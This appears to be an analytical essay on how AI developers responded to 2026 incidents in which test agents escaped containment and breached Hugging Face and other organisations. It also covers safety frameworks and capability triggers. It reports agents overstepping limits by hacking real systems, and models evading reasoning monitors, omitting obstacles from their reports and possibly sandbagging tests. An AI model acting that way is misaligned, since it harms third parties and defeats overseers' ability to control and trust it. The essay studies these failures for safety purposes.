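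The agents had entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. California says about 1,200 agents used the message board, about 700 of them took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day.

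Some of the warnings were much more informative than others. Suppose OpenAI's staff put the chance that agents had escaped from a given test at 1%. The agents' task was to attack software, so an alert that they were searching for weaknesses is little evidence of an escape. If such an alert sounds in 90% of harmless tests and 99% of escapes, it raises the chance only to 1.1%. Messages between agents that should be working alone are stronger evidence. If they appear in 1% of harmless tests and 50% of escapes, they raise the chance to 34%. These figures are invented, but they show why staff could reasonably have dismissed the June alert and should have investigated the messages in May. As in the disasters that Turner studied, the people who had the important information were different from those who later had to act on it.

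OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have prevented the breach, but did not run them on these tests. The monitors read the step-by-step reasoning that its models write as they work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because its researchers had used what they learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching such behaviour.

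### Further incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, dating back to April, that it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI had made its own announcement nine days earlier, so Anthropic may have looked for such breaches because of its competitor's experience, much as coal mines seemed to become safer after accidents elsewhere. Meta has also revealed that its models gained access to a real organisation's systems during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

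OpenAI then disclosed more incidents of its own. On 17 September it reported six, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 25 September it said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). In October it added four incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of the new incidents critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

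One of the most sensitive breaches was in Australia. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, citing The Atlantic, reports that OpenAI's models accessed government records in a database of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and tried to access those of at least three other agencies. The Western Journal is a partisan American outlet, but California's complaint also describes access to a foreign government's health data. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known about the breach if OpenAI had not told them.

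On 20 September, two months after OpenAI began tightening its controls, another agent escaped during training. It got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions. OpenAI described the event again on 18 November, in a long statement about how it manages risk.

The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing in at least 80 incidents and had made only 27 of them public. It attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI itself, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. It is hard to know how alarming this is without a list of the incidents, because looking up one web page and breaking into a hospital's records could each count as one.

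### What the developers changed

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each run to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. (In reinforcement learning, a model is trained with rewards for good results.) OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, and moved staff to work on security and safety. It paused training partly because of the breach and partly because it was worried about how capable its next model, Astra, might be at cyber attacks.

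The company then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

This is a contingency plan triggered by the alert. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, so if staff meet both targets, they should stop an agent within about an hour of detection. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, or about $200,000 for every $1 million it spends on running models under this system.

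OpenAI has also started rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Before the breach, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to get the answer, including breaking into other companies' systems.

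On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to show that a risk is acceptable. Several senior managers could each veto a run, and their handling of safety would count in their performance reviews, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use a finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

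The proposal would give each training run a named owner and attach a consequence to poor safety work, two features that Britain's pandemic planning lacked. It also ties the review to something the company wants to do, so managers can't let the deadline pass. But the managers with a veto would all work for the developer, and some would be judging research they were responsible for. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a process. In September it had called them an aspiration, and nobody outside the company has shown how close the new documents come to that aspiration.

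On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that let four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety and blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators. But he argues that the agreements fall short of a promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports but can't suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. This makes Apollo's work more independent than the chemical companies' self-assessments under Responsible Care. However, American nuclear inspectors are backed by a regulator that can close a plant, and the agreements don't appear to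 give Apollo a comparable power to stop a training run.

Anthropic made some similar changes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In November it announced stricter evaluation rules and a pause in some tests that gave models internet access, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It also told Axios that it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen security.

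### What had resumed by December

Most of the work that OpenAI had stopped was under way again by late November, though under tighter controls.

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | When | Position by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its next models for release | Two weeks in summer | Resumed |
| Its largest planned training run | Summer | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Late September | Resumed by 1 October |
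| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Dropped, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Live internet access during training of its most advanced models | After the July breach | Still off |

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August. Only two days before the restart, the company had written that the run was still on hold. It had said it wanted more evidence from smaller runs first, but that evidence may have been nearly complete by then.

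OpenAI says its September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, whereas California says five. Both may be right, because 1 October is 11 days after the agent escaped and six days after OpenAI announced the pause. If OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first, California's figure better measures how long the wider work was paused.

Some of the new controls have already lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI said in November that it monitored its most advanced models in most settings, including whenever its own staff used them with tools. It had also built Control Room, a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of receiving an order. OpenAI's *Safety* page dates the system to 9 November. Four months is a short time, though, compared with Britain's pandemic board, which was still meeting more than a year after it was set up.

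OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which safety tests changed a commercial decision. The model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and it more often acted without permission, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said this was separate from the agent that escaped in September. Altman described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI might therefore have shelved it even without the lessons of the summer.

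### Rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe

On 9 October Axios reported that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyber attack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the story.

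The executives were mainly concerned with politics. They expected the public to turn against AI, and they expected Democrats, who they assumed would gain power in the November elections, to try to shut it down quickly. Much of the planning was about educating members of Congress. The companies did not think regulation could pass yet, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

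The Axios story relies largely on unnamed sources. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it did not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* and Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* repeat the Axios story and do not confirm it independently. Entrepreneur adds that some security specialists doubt the worst predictions, including Greg Notch of the security company Expel, who called it "far-fetched" that a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

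OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise. The exercise could also be part of scenario planning if managers test their main decisions against the scenarios, but the company has not said whether they do. Axios does not report when the exercises began. OpenAI may have held them for years, in which case the summer's incidents did not prompt them but could have changed what the teams rehearse.

Outsiders can also plan for a disaster. In October 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, produced a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone badly wrong and work backwards to find out how. The Belfer Center's pre-mortem covers people who use AI to do harm, whereas OpenAI's new controls mostly deal with agents that exceed their instructions. Outsiders have less reason than a developer's executives to avoid a scenario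 that threatens the developer's business. But they can't stop a training run or change a product, so their work will matter only if a developer or a government acts on it.

### Learning, satisfying others or resisting

OpenAI's new controls are good evidence that it learned from the July breach. They specify who must act and when, and they take more computing power and time than symbolic measures usually do. Staff also began stopping the tests on 19 July, two days before the public knew that OpenAI was involved.

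The order of events also fits the view that OpenAI was trying to satisfy others. While the warnings were private, testing continued or resumed within days. The long pauses and new rules came after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. However, the July breach was far more serious than anything OpenAI's staff are known to have seen before, so managers who cared only about the danger would also have reacted more strongly to it. A better test would be how OpenAI responded to an equally serious incident that stayed private. California's figures imply at least 53 incidents that the company had not made public, and OpenAI's internal records of those could show whether it tightened controls without public scrutiny.

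The focus on Congress also suggests that developers are planning in order to satisfy others. If Axios is right, executives spent much of their effort on the political reaction to a disaster. Writing for OpenAI in September, Lehane (2026) had already called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Such rules could reassure the public. They could also make competitors pay for similar safeguards, which would help a company that already spends heavily on monitoring.

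But there are good reasons to prepare lawmakers before a crisis. If Congress had never thought about AI agents, it might have no suitable law ready after a large attack, just as the British Treasury had none for Northern Rock. Briefings that explain how to halt a dangerous training run, for example, could help in a crisis even if developers also hope to protect themselves.

Sources also disagree about why OpenAI signed agreements with outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the agreements to political pressure, since OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between developers and the US government. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The accord has no legal force, but a company facing a lawsuit and a sceptical public can still feel pressure.

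Late disclosure is the main evidence of resistance. OpenAI did not publish what its staff had seen in May until 26 August, and it announced some serious incidents only months after they happened. California also accuses it of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public information. OpenAI says it has published a detailed report, notified the organisations affected and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

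It matters whether OpenAI found these incidents late or kept quiet about them. Suppose a company's agents escape 20 times a month, and it detects and reports 10% of the escapes, or two. If better controls then halve the number of escapes and better monitoring raises detection to 90%, the company will report nine a month. Searching old records would add more. A run of late disclosures could therefore come from a company that had started looking properly, as long as it reported each incident soon after finding it. OpenAI did this with Hugging Face, which it notified as soon as it had made the connection.

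The escape on 20 September shows that the new controls had gaps, but it is weaker evidence of resistance. OpenAI had said in August that much of its research had yet to move to the more secure systems, and the agent that escaped did much less damage than those in July. After the September escape, the company paused more of its work than it had over the summer. Still, it had allowed training to resume before closing every route to the internet, even though the July breach had shown its managers that agents would look for one.

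OpenAI's response does not fully fit the resistance view, because its leaders have gone beyond securing test environments and at least raised the question of whether the company is developing more capable models too quickly. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, argued on 22 November for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them. According to the same article, people at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had adopted either option for its next generation of models, and OpenAI had released two new models the week before.

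## How AI developers plan for sudden jumps in capability

OpenAI tightened its controls in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into another company. Developers also publish safety frameworks containing plans that are meant to start before any harm occurs. In August 2026 OpenAI acted on one of these plans because it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It paused part of the work on Astra and released the model, with limits, four weeks later.

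A safety framework can therefore change what a developer does. But it works only if the developer has enough time to respond between the warning and the danger, and there is no such time if the jump in capability is large enough.

### Safety frameworks as contingency plans

A safety framework has the same parts as a contingency plan. It names a capability that could do great harm, commits the developer to testing new models for it, and sets out how the developer will respond if a model reaches a certain level of that capability. The port's equivalent is the rule that the harbour master may hire a rail shuttle once the canal has been closed for five days.

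OpenAI wrote its first framework in December 2023, before it thought any of its models posed severe risks. OpenAI (2023) described it as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

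OpenAI sets two levels for each capability. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

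Before running automated tests, OpenAI's staff decide which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a given level of capability. A group of OpenAI's leaders then reviews the results and uses its own judgement, so a high score alone does not trigger the contingency plan. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

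Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have similar documents.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by a model, automated research | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, evading human control |
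| Trigger | Tests and judgement point to High or Critical | The company judges that a model has reached a threshold | A test reaches an alert level set below the dangerous one |
| Action | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Reports on the risks and safeguards, with a pause only under some conditions | A response plan, then a review of safeguards before release |
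| Who can waive it | The chief executive, unless the board reverses him | Anthropic's leaders | Google's internal committees |

All three companies keep the decision for themselves, but governments sometimes intervene. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June 2026. Mythos 5 later returned in a limited form with added safeguards.

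Governments have also begun to require documents of this kind. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to show how its practices fitted new rules in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wrote the new document at least partly to satisfy regulators. That explanation fits the Preparedness Framework less well, because OpenAI wrote it before those rules applied.

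### The Astra trigger in August 2026

On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through tools.

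OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" of Astra until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for the Critical level, so OpenAI had to settle the standard after the warning. It then continued whatever work on Astra met that standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Britain's financial authorities were likewise still preparing their new law when Northern Rock got into trouble.

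The requirements delayed work at OpenAI. The company said on 18 August that a significant number of training runs and tests involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It moved safety research to those systems first.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. In one assessment, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web page. The declaration did not delay Astra's release two days later, because OpenAI by then judged its safeguards good enough. The useful trigger came earlier, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

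OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). For everyone else, it relied on several layers of protection, starting with the model's own refusals. In tests where people tried to trick the model into forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other systems to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

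One of those systems monitors the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to. The company found Astra better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so the evasion may matter little in ordinary use, but it would matter more if a future model tried to evade the monitors without being told to.

By November it was harder to tell how strictly OpenAI limited the use of its models for hacking. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that OpenAI had rated a specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and offered it only to selected security teams. Two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, the company put models with comparable abilities on open sale. OpenAI planned to give only a separately approved group a version of the new model that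 refuses fewer hacking requests, so ordinary customers can do less than the open sale suggests. But anyone who gets around the refusals and monitors can use the same abilities.

The Astra episode is the best evidence that a safety framework can affect a developer's decisions. OpenAI acted within a day, before anyone outside had reported harm from the model. It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the framework, because OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face breach and might have held back some of the same work without any trigger.

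### The shelved release and its replacement

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of how the model behaved, not how capable it was. The model overstepped its authority and reported poorly on its work, which the capability levels in the framework would not have revealed. OpenAI now cites the decision as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards, though its chief executive had described it as normal business.

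OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and was better at evading monitors in some tests. It was therefore still weak on one of the points for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may have been better than that model.

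GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines this level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and set it partly as an early warning. At the Critical level, a model would help produce in about four weeks the kind of improvement that took five times as long in 2024, and would keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would need to make significant progress on safety and security before reaching High, because it would have little time to start afterwards.

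### Anthropic's dropped pledge

While OpenAI was applying its rule about Critical models, Anthropic had a weaker commitment. Its framework, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

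Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This resembles what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is better off if all developers slow down, but any that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic also pointed out that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Transformer described the change as "the end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, one of the organisations that now examine OpenAI's models from inside, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic is uncertain about its tests, so a fixed trigger would probably cause some false alarms. That uncertainty is also a reason to want a trigger, because without one, staff who are unsure have to argue for stopping each time.

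The condition about competitors also weakens the policy when developers are closest together, which is when managers are under the most pressure to release a model too early. Suppose Anthropic needs two months to finish its safeguards. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it can pause and still be first. But if it is only one month ahead, it would lose its lead by pausing, and the new policy would not require it to pause.

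Anthropic paused some work in August 2026 even though it had dropped the pledge. But the pause lasted only weeks and came after the company disclosed breaches. The pledge would have mattered most if pausing had threatened Anthropic's place in the market, and nobody knows what the company would do then. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky capability jumps, which would make pausing less of a disadvantage.

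### How early a trigger must be

A trigger is useful only if the developer has time to act on it. Suppose a developer needs six months to build safeguards against a dangerous capability, and the capability doubles every four months. In six months it will grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. To have the safeguards ready in time, the developer must start when its models are at about 35% of the dangerous level. In general, if safeguards take *L* months and the capability doubles every *D* months, the trigger must be at 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the dangerous level.

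Developers also test only at intervals. If they test every two months, a model may pass the trigger just after one test, and they may not notice until the next. They then need to allow eight months rather than six.

| Capability doubles every | Growth in six months | Trigger with constant testing | Trigger with a test every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 50% | 40% |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 35% | 25% |
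| 2 months | 8 times | 12.5% | 6% |

The calculation requires a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A score out of 100 doesn't work, because it flattens as it nears the top. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows what level is dangerous. If the true level is half what the developer thinks, a trigger at 35% of the assumed level is at 70% of the true one, which leaves about two months instead of six.

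OpenAI's experience with its models' hacking ability gives a rough idea of how much notice a developer may get. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and six months later it could no longer rule out Critical. Six months should have been just enough under the assumptions above. But much of the work on Astra did not meet the new security requirements in August, so either the safeguards take longer than six months or OpenAI did not start on all of them in February.

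An early trigger is burdensome because it goes off while models are still fairly harmless. If it is set at 6% of the dangerous level, every new model may set it off, and it no longer works as a warning. In that case, the developer would do better to assume that the danger is close and prepare for it all the time. OpenAI came close to this in December 2025. It was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in hacking, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

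Pausing is the other way to gain time. If the trigger is set at 50% of the dangerous level and the capability doubles every four months, the developer has four months before the danger arrives. If its safeguards take six months to finish, it can stop making the model more capable for two months while it completes them. A developer that will not pause has to set its trigger early enough to finish its safeguards in time. Anthropic's change of policy therefore makes early warnings more important, but they are difficult to get if its tests are as unclear as it says.

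### Jumps that pass the trigger

Even an early trigger fails if capability rises too far in one step. Suppose the trigger is at 12.5% of the dangerous level and the current model is at 12%. The developer finds a better training method, and its next model is nine times as capable, which puts it at 108%. The model is already dangerous when the trigger goes off. Lowering the trigger to 5% would not help if a model just below it were followed by one more than twenty times as capable. Any trigger above zero can be too high if the jump is large enough, and calculations that assume steady doubling cannot predict the size of the next jump.

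Large jumps in capability have happened, at least on particular tests. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and another OpenAI model scored 76% on it three months later. If OpenAI had set a trigger at 50%, its staff would have seen one score well below it and the other well above it. These were different models, though, and a jump on one exercise need not mean an equal jump in the harm a model could do.

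Tests can also become useless faster than people can build them, because a test that every new model passes gives no warning of the next jump. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months designing a simulated company network in which a model had to obtain an administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours and for about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but more slowly, while earlier OpenAI models never had. The institute's head had not expected a model to succeed for at least a few more months. The network was simpler than a real company's and had no security team watching it, and the institute tested the model without its usual safeguards.

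Some apparent jumps come from bad measurement. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A model may also do worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz suspects that it held back in biology tests. If he is right, a developer might not discover a rise in capability until someone uses the model outside a test.

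### What scenario planning adds

Scenario planning can help managers prepare for sudden jumps in capability because they do not have to predict when one will come. They can imagine one future in which capability keeps doubling steadily, one in which it rises tenfold in a month, and one in which it stalls, and then ask which preparations would be worth having in each.

Suppose four of the six months of work on safeguards go into secure computer systems that protect against many dangers, and the other two into protections against one particular capability. If the developer builds the secure systems in advance, it needs only two months after a warning. If capability doubles every two months, it can then set the trigger at 50% of the dangerous level instead of 12.5%. If a sudden jump takes the model past the trigger and the danger level at once, the developer has to pause for two months instead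 of six. If capability stalls, the developer has paid for security it did not need yet, but as with the port's staged terminal, this loss is small compared with what it saves if capability jumps.

OpenAI has started similar planning for biology. According to its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company is preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level and is developing "four representative scenarios" to help plan safeguards. These may be four ways someone could misuse a model rather than four different futures. Still, OpenAI is doing this work before the trigger, whereas in August it had to define its safeguards for hacking afterwards.

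Scenarios can also include events that a safety framework leaves out because they do not concern the developer's own model. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* offers chief executives four futures: continued rapid progress, a catastrophe, a political movement to shut AI down, and slower, messier change. A developer could use the political movement scenario to ask how it would maintain its safeguards if it suddenly lost most of its income. The four scenarios overlap somewhat, since a catastrophe would probably lead to the political movement. The writer also calls rapid progress his dominant assumption, which makes that future more of a forecast than a scenario.

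Scenarios are of little use if nobody rehearses them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and focused instead on continuously attacking its own safeguards. These attacks find technical weaknesses better than drills do, but they do not show whether the chief executive and the board could agree within a day to stop a training run. The preparedness exercises that OpenAI has since confirmed holding could show this if they include a capability jump.

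### When a rival makes the jump

A competitor's new model can also upset a developer's assumptions, and the first risk is then to the developer's business. Google had built capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had been slow to offer them to the public, partly to protect its reputation. ChatGPT was an ignored shock for Google, because Google could have foreseen that someone else would release a capable chatbot.

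Google's managers declared a "code red". In January 2023 the New York Times reported that the company planned to speed up its ethical reviews of new AI products and reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, that February. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, a lasting change in how the company worked, but most of its known response was about releasing products sooner.

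The second shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model at a reportedly much lower cost. Investors sold shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which lost almost $600 billion of its value in one day. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. It released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had already promised a new model for about that time, so DeepSeek may have made little difference to the date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

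Neither episode is known to have led to scenario planning. Developers may have done some in private, but the publicly known responses were mostly faster releases, reorganisation and lobbying. This would be expected if managers saw a rival's jump mainly as a commercial threat. Google also planned to loosen its reviews, which contradicts the idea that a shock makes companies more careful.

Three months after R1 appeared, OpenAI added a contingency plan for rivals' releases to its safety framework. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not present the plan as a response to DeepSeek.

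### RAND's crisis games

Jumps in capability would also affect governments and workers. RAND, where Herman Kahn worked on scenarios during the Cold War, ran 26 tabletop exercises between April 2025 and May 2026. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes them as games about economic crises that follow the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

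The games typically had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former government officials, business and civil-society leaders, and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND's researchers gave them a plausible crisis and asked them to work out what it would mean and what to do. Note-takers recorded the discussions on a standard form. The researchers then used an AI tool to combine the findings and checked the result.

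In nearly every game, players warned that AI could put people out of work faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could help them. They also worried that tax revenue would shrink as wages fell, and that a few AI companies could become as powerful as governments. They found no good answer to competition with China, since slowing down risked losing ground and speeding up could worsen these problems at home. RAND recommends that governments authorise emergency spending in advance, to begin once job losses pass a set level. This contingency plan would spare legislators from writing one during the crisis.

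The games are useful for finding gaps of this kind, but they provide no evidence about how likely such a crisis is, because the researchers told the players that it had happened. The agreement across 26 games is also less impressive than it sounds, because players who receive similar scenarios tend to raise similar problems, and experts on AI policy may have arrived with the same worries. RAND did not compare the players with a group that discussed the economy without a scenario, or report whether anyone changed a decision afterwards. The players mainly rehearsed what governments would do, so the games do not show how a developer's managers would behave if their own model made the jump.

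### The charge that developers have no adequate plan

Critics have long complained that the frameworks commit developers to too little. When OpenAI published its second version, ailabwatch wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was clearer than the first but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially against models that act on their own. The critic's main objection was that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. In the Astra release, for example, OpenAI decided that a refusal rate of 91.5% was sufficient when combined with its other protections, but it had not published a minimum rate beforehand.

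Mowshowitz also writes that OpenAI does not seem to have any plan to fix a weakness in its monitoring. The company relies heavily on reading its models' reasoning, but each new version of Astra has been better than the last at evading the monitors in some tests. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios. Someone who accepts that estimate will find it hard to regard any existing framework as enough.

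OpenAI replies that it does not depend on any one protection. In November it described separate layers of monitoring, training and containment, with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to customers. It is also working on better ways to measure how well its monitors can follow a model's reasoning. It defends the lack of detail by arguing that safety documents for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody fully expected. Both companies can add that they have slowed down when they thought it necessary, and that stopping for longer would achieve little unless others stopped too.

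These answers reasonably address the complaint that the frameworks do not list every safeguard, since OpenAI could not have known in 2025 exactly which protections Astra would need. They do less to justify leaving the stopping point open. Before training a model, a developer can publish which test results would make it stop and how good its safeguards must be before it continues. The figures may prove wrong, but outsiders could see whether the developer kept to them.
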